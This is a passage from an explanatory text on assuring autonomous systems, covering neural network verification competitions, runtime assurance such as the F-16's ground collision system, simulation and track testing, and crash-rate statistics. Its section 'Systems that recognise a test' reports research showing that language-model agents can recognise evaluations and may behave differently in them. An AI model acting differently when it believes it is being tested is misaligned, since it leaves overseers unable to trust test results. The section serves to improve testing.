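The difficulty comes from the neurons in ACAS Xu, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative number with zero. Each neuron therefore has two modes, and 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, note that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case.

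A very small network shows how tools avoid trying every combination. It has one input, *x*, between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs *x* if *x* is positive and zero otherwise. Another outputs −*x* if *x* is negative and zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and the engineer wants to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. A tool that tracks only ranges calculates that each output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum could be as high as 2, and the proof fails. The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never active together. The tool then splits the input range at *x* = 0. In each half, one neuron always outputs zero, so the sum cannot exceed 1 and the property is proved. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best tools have converged on a more refined version of this method, running on graphics processors.

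The 2025 competition included networks of very different sizes:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools had to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Turn advisories across ranges of aircraft positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Whether tiny pixel changes alter the label |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | Whether pixel changes alter the label |
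| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Whether tiny pixel changes alter the label |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Whether changes to one or more pixels alter the label |

An entry in this table does not mean that any tool solved the problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 checks in the main track, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. Its score was high enough that it must have earned points on all 16 main benchmarks, including the CIFAR-100 classifiers, although some of those points may have come from counterexamples. The VGG-16 network was in a separate track for benchmarks that fewer teams wanted to count. Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty, since the main track included networks with 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

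*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, up from seven. The winner was again α,β-CROWN, which can process convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks. Teams still ran their tools on the ACAS Xu, VGG-16 and small vision transformer benchmarks, and the organisers still call neural network verification an open problem.

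### When the verifier is wrong

Verification tools can have bugs. One benchmark in the 2025 competition, SoundnessBench, consists entirely of false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find, so a tool that reports a proof of one probably has a bug.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many methods treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the hardware. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another. They scored the tools twice, first strictly and then with a tolerance of one millionth when judging counterexamples. CORA had 2 wrong or unsupported answers under strict scoring and 20 with the tolerance, while α,β-CROWN had none under either.

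For 2026, the organisers required the input of every counterexample to meet the specification exactly and specified which software computes the output. Ladner and colleagues accept that the result in a borderline case can still depend on the details of the computation. An engineer can reduce this risk by proving a slightly stricter property than the system needs, such as stopping within 29 metres when the requirement is 30.

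### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

The properties of ACAS Xu are easy to specify because its inputs have physical meanings. But the inputs of a neural network that processes camera images are pixel brightness values. To prove that the network detects every pedestrian within 30 metres, an engineer would have to define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian within that distance.

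Defining a person as an upright shape with a head and two legs excludes a wheelchair user, a person bending to tie a shoelace, and a child half hidden by a van. A looser definition includes posters and shop-window dummies. If engineers could write the right definition as a formula, they could program it and would not need to train a network. Farrell and colleagues accordingly list the correctness of computer vision among the things that existing specification languages do not capture. They suggest languages that include probability, so that engineers could claim reliable detection on data similar to the training data without claiming perfection.

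Researchers have two partial ways round the problem. One is to take a picture that a person has labelled and prove that small changes to it do not alter the network's answer. For the vision transformers in the table, each of the 3,072 input values may rise or fall by 1/255, one step of brightness. These changes can produce as many as 3³⁰⁷² images, far more than anyone could test, but to a person they all look like the same picture. A proof about one photograph of a pedestrian does not cover the next photograph of the same pedestrian. The transformers also label only about 60 percent of unaltered images correctly. Another benchmark checks whether an indoor robot still recognises an object after its camera moves, but the movements can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

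The alternative is to replace the camera with a second network that draws images. In one benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the image, and the tools check whether the estimate is close enough. The region now has only five inputs, and the requirement is easy to state. But the proof covers only images the generator can draw, and a real camera will record others.

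In the braking example, the proof assumes that the car has correctly detected a pedestrian at 30 metres. Evidence for that assumption has to come mainly from tests.

### Networks that control movement

Control suits proof better than perception does, because positions and speeds are few and well defined. Sasaki and colleagues ran a friendly competition in 2026 on small networks that control a moving system. The competing tools compute a reachable set, the region containing every state the system could be in at each step. If the region never touches the unsafe states, the controller is safe for the period covered. The tools have to overestimate the region slightly at each step, and the excess can build up.

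The verification tool CORA took about three seconds to prove that a cruise controller, a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons, keeps a safe distance when the car ahead suddenly slows down. The proof covers the following five seconds of driving and starting distances of 79 to 100 metres. On a spacecraft docking problem, the simulations looked stable, but the computed set of reachable states grew so fast that CORA could neither prove nor refute the property, so the result is not evidence that the controller is dangerous.

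The most instructive case is VerticalCAS, a set of nine small networks that advise a pilot whether to climb or descend. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below another aircraft for ten seconds. Most advisories leave the pilot some choice of acceleration. The CORA analysis covered two kinds of pilot, one who always chooses the middle acceleration and one who chooses whichever acceleration brings the aircraft closer together.

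| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle option | Worst option |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violation found |
| 25.5 | Violation found | Violation found |
| 28.5 | Violation found | Violation found |

CORA verified that the networks are safe at 19.5 feet per second with both kinds of pilot. At 22.5 feet per second, the same networks are safe with one kind of pilot and unsafe with the other. The proof therefore depends on how the pilot follows the advice, and a designer who assumes the middle option has to tell both the tester and the pilot about that assumption.

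Designers can also make proof easier by changing how they train a controller. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a robot's navigation controller trained in the ordinary way, but about two seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states at a time.

### Runtime assurance

When engineers cannot prove that a complex controller is safe, they can surround it with a simpler runtime assurance system. A monitor measures how close the system is to a safety limit, a switching rule decides when to take control away from the complex controller, and a backup controller brings the system to safety. Engineers then don't have to prove anything about the complex controller, but they do have to show that the monitor measures correctly, that the rule acts while the backup can still succeed, and that the backup works from every state in which it may take over.

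In the braking example, the backup controller brakes as hard as it can. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, a car at 15 metres per second travels 1.5 metres between checks. On a dry road the rule must therefore act when an obstacle is 26.25 + 1.5 = 27.75 metres away. On a wet road it must act at 46.5 metres.

Choosing between these figures means trading late intervention against false alarms. With the wet-road setting, the car makes an emergency stop on a dry day for a pedestrian 40 metres away, although the complex controller would have slowed down smoothly. Such stops annoy passengers and can cause a rear-end collision. With the dry-road setting, the car hits the pedestrian at more than 10 metres per second in the rain. A road-surface sensor would allow the rule to adapt, but the safety argument would then depend on that sensor too.

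The monitor can also miss the same things as the system it checks. If it gets its distances from the same camera network, it will miss the same pedestrians. There may also be no obvious safe fallback. Stopping is usually safe for a car but impossible for an aeroplane in flight. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines, where there is no GPS. Its engineers chose to have it retrace its path and land after a failure such as a lost signal.

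### The F-16's ground collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same idea with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. It prevents "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often after losing consciousness or becoming disoriented. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports 34 such F-16 accidents in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 percent of all F-16 pilot deaths to this type of accident.

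The system locates the aircraft by GPS and compares its predicted path with a digital terrain map, as the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* explains. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G until it is clear of the ground, according to Air Force Reserve Command.

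The designers dealt with false alarms by making the system act late. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it takes over when a computer can still save the aircraft but an unaided pilot no longer could. Before it acts, the pilot sees converging chevrons on the display and hears a warning. The pilot can help with the recovery or switch the system off. The first pilot it saved pulled 7 G himself and recovered at 1,680 feet, about 1,300 feet higher than the automatic manoeuvre would have managed. Because the system acts so late, pilots can still fly low on purpose. This mattered because fighter pilots at first opposed the system, as Space Daily's *NASA-Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot In Fourth Confirmed Rescue* recounts.

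According to Air Combat Command, engineers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure on 103 test flights before the system entered service. The same result from independent samples of real use would rule out a failure rate above about one in 560 with 95 percent confidence. These recoveries support a weaker conclusion because they were staged, with about 16 on each flight.

The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2013. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from the manufacturer, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The page describes the system's 2019 introduction on the F-35 as a plan, so the total has probably grown. Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement seems sound when the pilot was unconscious. For cases where pilots did react, Popular Science quotes the Air Force Safety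 Center's finding that their actions alone would have come too late. A count of saves does not measure how often the system intervened needlessly or failed to prevent a crash.

Auto GCAS also deals with an unusually simple hazard, unlike a car driving among pedestrians, because the ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and pulling up is nearly always the right response.

### Four systems compared

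Farrell and colleagues compare 11 case studies, and four of them show how engineers combine proof with other evidence.

| System | Formal verification | Tests and monitoring | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space debris removal | Static proofs about the grasping software | Simulation, physical tests and runtime monitors | Assuring software after it is built; moving from simulation to hardware |
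| Underwater vehicle | The sonar network and parts of the vehicle's overall behaviour | Simulation and runtime monitoring | Uncertain surroundings that the vehicle can only partly observe |
| Home robot | Model checking of decision rules | None listed | Varied users and changing homes |
| Nuclear inspection robot | Model checking of program code | Simulation and runtime monitoring | Showing that the assurance is acceptable in a nuclear setting |

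The debris robot has to find a suitable place to grip a piece of space debris, grasp it and pull it in without a collision. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements for the existing software. They proved some properties with the program verifier Dafny and monitored others while the robot ran. The monitors detected the faults that the engineers deliberately introduced. But the limits of the physical hardware caused problems for some requirements that had appeared satisfactory in simulation, much as the proof that assumes a dry road doesn't hold in the rain.

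The underwater vehicle uses sonar to follow pipes or cables through currents that are not fully known beforehand. Its engineers verified the network that interprets the sonar images, though this verification has the same limits as for any perception network. They also developed ways to recompute the vehicle's reachable states during a mission, so the analysis can account for conditions as they arise.

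The home robot, a Care-O-bot in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire, chooses its actions by high-level rules, which suit model checking well. Users can also create new behaviours from existing parts, which makes them designers. The original proof may not cover these new behaviours, so the researchers also provided support for verifying them. The robot's perception and movement still need other methods of verification, especially since a home may contain children and pets.

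The proposed design for the nuclear robot, which photographs areas containing radioactive material, includes a safety system that runs in parallel with the controller and monitors it. The two must be physically separate and independent to reduce the risk that they share the same faults. The nuclear industry still makes limited use of AI because it is hard to demonstrate that AI is safe.

In another of the cases, a robot must check a person's gaze, hand position and grip before handing them a table leg. Researchers combined formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and used the results of each to improve the models or requirements of the others. Farrell and colleagues say it remains unclear how much confidence each method adds, how to combine the results into a single safety argument, and whether methods applied to the same system verify the same property.

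## Tests in simulation and on closed tracks

The proof about the braking car assumed that the car detects a pedestrian at 30 metres and that its brakes reach a certain strength. Engineers check such assumptions by putting the car, or a simulation of it, in situations where they might not hold. They run most of these tests in simulation, where a pedestrian can step in front of the car thousands of times without anyone getting hurt. Tests on a closed track are slower and cost more, but they test the real car and its brakes.

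### From a described situation to a single run

Scenario-based testing starts with a situation described in words and ends with a run in which every detail has a value. Ničković (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*, traces the method to the PEGASUS research project and lists four levels of scenario: functional, abstract, logical and concrete.

An experiment in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows how an engineer gets from a functional scenario to a concrete one. The functional scenario says in plain words that a car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road and hesitates on the way. An abstract scenario puts the same situation into a form that software can process, with relations such as "the pedestrian stops in the car's path" but no numbers. The logical scenario adds parameters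 and their ranges. Fremont and colleagues varied how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. A concrete scenario gives each parameter one value, for example 9 seconds, 3 metres and 2 seconds, so that the simulator can run it.

The engineers also need a rule for deciding whether a run passes. Fremont and colleagues wrote theirs in a form of temporal logic that gives each run a score as well as a pass or fail. Suppose the car must stay at least 2 metres from the pedestrian. A run scores 3 if the car stays 5 metres away and 0.1 if it stays 2.1 metres away. Both runs pass, but the engineers can use the low score to decide where to look for a failure.

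Three parameters are manageable, but a busier scenario could easily have ten, including the speed of an oncoming van, the angle of the sun and the wetness of the road. If each takes ten values, there are ten billion concrete scenarios, again too many to try. Ten values may also be too few. Ten starting times spread evenly between 7 and 15 seconds are about 0.9 seconds apart. In that time, a pedestrian walking at 1 metre per second covers about 0.9 metres, enough to move from the middle of the car's path to its edge. The car could therefore pass the test at two neighbouring starting times and still hit the pedestrian at a time between them.

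Engineers search for dangerous scenarios instead of testing every possible one. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 110 studies of corner cases, which are unexpected situations that a driving system handles badly. Studies that set out to identify such cases usually combined a search algorithm with a simulator. The algorithm uses each result to choose the next scenario, so it can focus on a weakness. This method is much better at finding failures than at showing that few remain, because a search that stops finding them may only be stuck in one part of the range of scenarios.

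### Coverage and pass rates

Coverage is the share of items on a list that the tests have exercised, so it depends on the list. With the ten parameters of ten values each, testers can include every pair of values, such as wet road with low sun or low sun with a fast van, in just 121 well-chosen runs. They can then report 100 percent coverage of pairs after trying only about one in 80 million of the possible combinations. They may still miss a failure that occurs only when the road is wet, the sun is low and the pedestrian hesitates.

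A coverage percentage measures only how many of the listed scenarios were tested. *Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Ebert and Weyrich, 2019) identifies this limit to known scenarios as a weakness of simulation. The delivery drone's makers could have simulated every combination of wind, light and obstacle position without testing for a kite string, because nobody had included string as a parameter.

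A pass rate depends just as heavily on the choice of scenarios. Suppose a car passes every easy scenario and 80 percent of the hard ones. A suite of 9,000 easy and 1,000 hard scenarios gives it a pass rate of 98 percent. With the proportions reversed, the same car gets 82 percent. Neither figure measures how often the car will fail on the road, because neither suite has the same share of hard situations as the road. Searching for failures makes pass rates even harder to interpret, because a good search repeatedly selects scenarios that the car fails.

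Designers can raise the pass rate without making the car much safer. If they see every scenario and fix each failure, the car will eventually pass them all but may still fail on close variants. Testers can guard against this by hiding some scenarios from the designers. Anyone who is given the pass rate needs to know what mix of scenarios it covers and whether the designers had seen them.

### Estimating rare failures

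Testers could make the suite match real driving by drawing scenarios at their real frequencies, but nearly all the runs would then be uneventful. Suppose a pedestrian suddenly steps out in one encounter in 1,000, and the car hits 2 percent of those pedestrians and nobody else. The true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.02, or one in 50,000 encounters. Testers who simulate 10,000 encounters at random have an 82 percent chance of seeing no failures.

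Importance sampling gets round this. Testers sample the dangerous situations more often than they occur, then give each result less weight to make up for it. If *p*(*x*) is how often situation *x* occurs in reality and *q*(*x*) is how often it occurs in the tests, each failure counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a failure. Say the testers make half of their 10,000 runs sudden step-outs, and get the number of failures they should expect:

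| Encounter | Real frequency *p* | Test frequency *q* | Weight *p*/*q* | Runs | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden step-out | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.2 |

The estimate is 0.2/10,000, or one in 50,000, which is correct. The method works because a situation that turns up 500 times too often is given 1/500 of the weight, so the two effects cancel on average. With 100 failures, the estimate is typically within about 10 percent of the true rate. Random sampling would need about five million runs to be as accurate.

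The weights are only as accurate as *p*. If pedestrians step out three times as often as the testers believe, the estimate will be a third of the true value, and more runs will not reveal the error.

Testers can also be wrong about which situations are dangerous. Suppose the car also fails in one ordinary encounter in 20,000, perhaps because of a shadow. The true failure rate is then about 7 in 100,000, and most failures are of this kind. With 5,000 ordinary runs, the testers have a 78 percent chance of seeing none of these failures, in which case they will probably report a rate of about 2 in 100,000. If they see one, it carries a weight of almost 2, and the estimate rises to about 22 in 100,000. Importance sampling therefore needs some prior knowledge of where the failures are, and its estimates can be badly wrong when a failure occurs where nobody expected it.

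### A simulated crash rate

A whole drive is harder to weight than a single encounter because the weights of successive moments multiply. If a simulator doubles the chance of a dangerous move at each of ten moments and all ten moves occur, the run's weight is 1/1,024. Over longer drives, the weights vary so much that a few runs can determine the estimate. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng and colleagues addressed this by training a program to concentrate on the critical moments of a drive and leave the rest of the traffic unchanged.

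Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) built this method into *TeraSim*, an open-source traffic simulator. They say that it makes estimating crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, though several of them also worked on the Nature paper. The simulated traffic imitates recorded driving, and its drivers, cyclists and pedestrians sometimes make mistakes. For example, a driver who comes within 20 metres of a vehicle moving at least 5 metres per second slower may fail to brake. The researchers used real crash data to set how often such mistakes happen, and the trained program then makes them more likely when they would challenge the car under test.

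Sun and colleagues used TeraSim to test the planner of Autoware Universe, the part of this open-source driving system that decides where to drive and how fast. From about 6,000 episodes, which took 936 hours on several large cloud computers, they estimated one crash every 240 miles (4.16 × 10⁻³ per mile). They put the rate for an average human driver at one every 540,000 miles (1.86 × 10⁻⁶ per mile).

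In this test, the simulator gave the planner the exact position of every surrounding object and the state of every traffic light, so the planner never had to deal with a missed pedestrian or a misread signal. The estimate is therefore not the crash rate of a complete car running Autoware, but it does suggest that better cameras alone would not make such a car safe. A good result would have been much less informative, because the car could still have failed to see what it needed to avoid.

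The estimate also counts crashes regardless of fault. In a separate demonstration, a simulated driver cut in front of the Autoware car, which braked to a stop and then pulled away so cautiously that the vehicle behind ran into it. How often such crashes happen depends on how attentive the simulated drivers are. Sun and colleagues report no margin of error, but their conclusion does not depend on a precise estimate. If the simulated traffic were ten times too dangerous, the planner would still crash about 200 times as often as a human driver. For a car that drives about as well as people do, even a twofold error could reverse the comparison, and developers would need crash records from the road to determine which is safer.

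### When simulation and reality disagree

A simulator can mislead testers in two ways. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) use "false confidence" for a test that passes in simulation but would fail in reality, and "false alarm" for one that fails in simulation but would pass in reality. Engineers lose time to false alarms, but false confidence can lead them to put a dangerous car on the road.

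Fremont and colleagues measured both errors with a full-size car. They built a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test track in California, and used it to simulate the hesitating pedestrian scenario. Then they staged selected cases on the real track with a pedestrian dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 percent were also unsafe on the track, and in one run the car hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3 percent were also safe on the track, and none ended in a collision. The smallest counts that give these percentages are 5 of 8 and 14 of 15, so the experiment may have been small.

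Simulation can miss many dangerous cases despite the second percentage, because simulated passes usually outnumber simulated failures. If a car failed 50 of 1,000 simulated cases and track tests confirmed the results at the rates Fremont and colleagues found, about 31 of the 50 failures and 64 of the 950 passes would be unsafe on the track. In simulation, the car would have passed about two thirds of the cases that were unsafe on the track. The real proportion could be quite different, because Fremont and colleagues chose their track cases deliberately rather than at random.

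Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked for the causes of such disagreements. They drove a model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the same tests in three other ways. The first was pure simulation. In the second, vehicle-in-the-loop, the real car moved around the room but its driving software received simulated sensor data. In the third, mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with simulated objects added.

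They tested two driving systems. A modular system detected obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path round them. An end-to-end system was a single neural network that turned camera images directly into steering. Both completed every run on the easiest course, whatever the method. The harder tests gave these failures:

| System and course | Real car | Pure simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
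|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

Simulation produced false confidence in the modular system. For the end-to-end system, it produced a false alarm on one course and false confidence on another, so engineers could not have corrected the results by assuming that the simulator was always too easy or always too hard. The numbers are small, so the modular system's result could be due to chance. If that system were equally likely to fail in both settings, all four failures would still happen on the real car in about one of every 26 experiments. The end-to-end results are less likely to be due to chance.

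A further test showed that the modular system's failures had come from perception. When the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car and the simulated car both completed all eight runs. TeraSim's test of the Autoware planner also gave the planner true positions, so it would have missed perception failures.

The simulated car's movement was also inaccurate. Its left turns were 45 percent too tight and its right turns only 14 percent too tight, probably because whoever calibrated the simulator had used right turns. But vehicle-in-the-loop runs, which combined real movement with simulated images, still led to the wrong conclusion about the end-to-end system, so better images would have helped more than better steering.

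These results are for a model car in two rooms, and a full-size car in traffic has different sensors and problems. Most researchers don't compare pass/fail verdicts from simulation and reality. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues examined 235 studies of the gap between the two, and only 34 reported outcomes such as collisions or near misses. Many more compared sensor data, for example by measuring how closely a simulated image resembles a photograph. An image can become more realistic without changing what the car does, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure if the car would otherwise have stopped just short of the pedestrian.

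Comparing two simulators is cheaper than comparing a simulator with a track, and disagreement between them is at least a warning. In *SimFusion* (2026), a simple simulator and a more detailed one agreed mostly on runs that the car passed. They agreed on a failure in only 1.7 percent of all scenarios, and they disagreed mainly in the dangerous ones. A high overall rate of agreement would therefore be weak evidence that a simulator is right about dangerous scenarios. Even full agreement wouldn't prove much, since two simulators can make the same mistake.

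Developers can check a simulator against the road by comparing rates of near misses, without waiting for crashes. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an invented example with 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road and 45 in 2,000 comparable scenarios in simulation. The rates are 3.4 and 2.25 percent, so the simulator seems to produce too few near misses, but with only 17 events on the road, the difference could be due to chance. A developer would need more road data before trusting or correcting the simulator. UN guidelines on automated driving also cover how to evaluate simulation tools.

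### Adding real hardware

After testing purely in simulation and before testing on open roads, engineers replace simulated parts with real ones. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a physical component receives simulated inputs. Ebert and Weyrich give the example of a camera pointed at a screen that plays videos of traffic. This test includes the camera's noise and distortion, but the screen cannot reproduce the glare of a low sun.

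Putting the car's real computer in the loop is a good way to find delays. On a dry road the braking car stops only 3.75 metres short of the pedestrian, and at 15 metres per second, braking a quarter of a second late would use up that distance. A simulation on a fast desktop machine might never show that the car's own computer is sometimes that late.

Vehicle-in-the-loop tests use the whole car in an empty space, where it brakes for simulated pedestrians, so no one is hurt if it fails to stop. Ebert and Weyrich describe a version for partly automated cars in which a person at the wheel also sees the simulated traffic. Testers can then observe how drivers respond when the system hands back control in situations too dangerous to stage with real vehicles.

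Track tests use a real car in an artificial situation, so tracks are the right place to measure the physical quantities that proofs and simulations assume. For example, the earlier guarantee that the car stops within 30 metres assumed that its brakes achieve at least 5 metres per second squared. To check this, a tester can wet the track, brake hard 30 times and measure the deceleration each time. If all 30 stops reach the required figure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the brakes fall short less than about one time in ten. This result applies only to those tyres on that asphalt, so worn tyres on a road covered in leaves need separate tests.

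The artificial parts of a track test can also be unrealistic. Dummies make only the movements that their equipment allows, and Fremont and colleagues used a part of GoMentum Station where the speed limit was under 30 miles per hour. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) addresses a subtler problem with rain machines. A machine's setting gives a nominal intensity, but the rain's effect on a sensor depends on the size and speed of the drops and on where they fall. Testers therefore have to compare the artificial rain with real rain before they can claim that a camera works in a downpour.

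### What human testers add

Nobody can watch 10,000 simulated runs, so software has to judge most of them. Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025) asked what this leaves for people to do in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, presented at the European safety and reliability conference. They work for DNV, a company that assesses ship safety, and the paper is about navigation systems that avoid collisions at sea without a human at the helm.

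In one automated test loop, a program generates an encounter between ships and a simulator runs it. A "test oracle", which decides whether a test has passed, then checks the result against the international collision regulations. A search uses the oracle's decisions to generate more encounters like those the system handled badly.

The oracle is the weak point, because the drafters of the regulations wrote them for experienced sailors. They kept terms such as "safe speed", "ample time" and "good seamanship" vague so that they would fit many situations. The specification problem therefore affects the tester's software as well as the ship's, since both need numbers that the regulations don't give. Suppose the oracle requires a passing distance of 500 metres. A ship that holds its course until the last moment and then swerves to clear the other ship by 510 metres would pass the test. A former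 captain watching the replay would see that the other ship's crew had good reason to expect a collision and might have swerved too.

Vasanthan and colleagues want human testers to set up and monitor the process, review the overall results critically, make spot checks and investigate individual cases by hand. If 1 percent of the oracle's passes are wrong, a tester who spot-checks 100 of them at random has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. Replaying the narrowest passes first would probably improve the odds. Testers can also write scenarios from accident reports or from weaknesses they have noticed, which adds situations that the generator's parameters do not include.

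Vasanthan and colleagues expect this work to give testers a detailed mental picture of what the system can and cannot do, much as Lyons and colleagues hoped scenario training would do for users. A tester with that picture can tell a ship's crew far more than they could learn from a certificate. However, the argument is conceptual and isn't supported by an experiment comparing human testers with automated evaluation alone. A tester who has watched hundreds of smooth runs might also come to trust the system too much.

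Automated testing has a clear advantage after a software update because testers can rerun the whole suite overnight. Vasanthan and colleagues say that the current rules for ships' equipment require consideration of design changes but do not explicitly require new software tests. They add that when a ship navigates itself, testers take on part of the navigator's responsibility, since there may be nobody on the bridge to correct a mistake the tests missed.

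### Systems that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a system behaves in a test as it would in the same situation outside. That assumption failed when the end-to-end network drove off the simulated track because the images looked unlike its training data. It can also fail for agents based on language models, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks from written instructions. These agents may detect that they are in a test and behave differently as a result.

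AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would outside the test, but testers can no longer assume so.

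An agent's ability to recognise tests could have a small or very large effect on their validity. Suppose an agent fails 10 of 1,000 tests and recognises 206 of them as tests. If recognition changes nothing, the failure rate is 1 percent. If the agent behaved well in all 206 only because it recognised them, and would otherwise have failed them all, the rate is 21.6 percent. Importance sampling cannot correct for this, because the weights adjust for how often a situation occurs, not how the agent behaves in it. Adding more tests of the same kind would not narrow the range either. Testers have to make their tests harder to tell from real work, or compare the agent's behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour in service.

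## Crash records of vehicles in service

Crash records come from real traffic, so they do not depend on how realistic a simulator is or on whether a system can detect that it is being tested. But serious crashes are rare, so a fleet has to drive an enormous distance before a good record becomes strong evidence of safety.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a failure, and failures happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of seeing none in *n* miles is then e^(−*rn*). To find the highest failure rate that still fits the clean record reasonably well, set this chance to 5 percent:

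e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3 and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true rate were above 3/*n*, a clean record this long would occur less than one time in 20. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. The same formula gives the figure of one in 560 for the F-16's 1,670 staged recoveries.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, the fleet would have to drive *n* = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

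A single death would raise the upper bound on the fatality rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the distance needed to about 435 million miles, but it would not show that the fleet is worse than human drivers. Measuring the rate to within 20 percent takes much more driving than putting an upper bound on it. Researchers need about 96 fatal crashes, because the margin of error is roughly 1.96/√96. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles.

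Ordinary crashes are much more frequent than fatal ones. In the cities where Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, first operated, human drivers have about four police-reported crashes per million miles on roads other than freeways. About 740,000 miles without such a crash would be enough to show that a fleet does no worse. Most studies therefore count ordinary crashes or injuries, and readers have to judge how much a good record on these indicates about the risk of deaths.

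### Two results from 1993

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA analysed this problem for aircraft long before driverless cars, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Civil aviation aims for no more than about one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this takes three billion hours of failure-free testing, which is over 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

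Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular shortcut in which several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority. If each program fails in one hour out of 100,000, and the failures are independent, two given programs fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so the failures may not be independent. Measuring how often the programs fail together would take about as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid.

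In the same year Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, which approaches the question from the other side. They asked what an engineer should expect after a system has run for *t* hours without failing. Suppose the engineer began with no reason to favour one failure rate over another. Bayes' rule then gives a failure rate of λ a probability density of *t*e^(−λ*t*), and averaging over all the possible rates gives:

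chance of surviving another *s* hours = *t*/(*t* + *s*)

A system that has run for some length of time without failing, say 1,000 hours, has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. To be 99 percent sure of the next 1,000 hours, the engineer first needs 99,000 failure-free hours. To claim more than this, the engineer has to begin with good evidence of another kind, such as a proof or the record of a very similar system.

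Driving is a less extreme case than flying. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the American fatality rate is about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving. A large fleet can collect enough hours within a few years, but its software will have changed many times by then.

### What happens to old miles when the software changes

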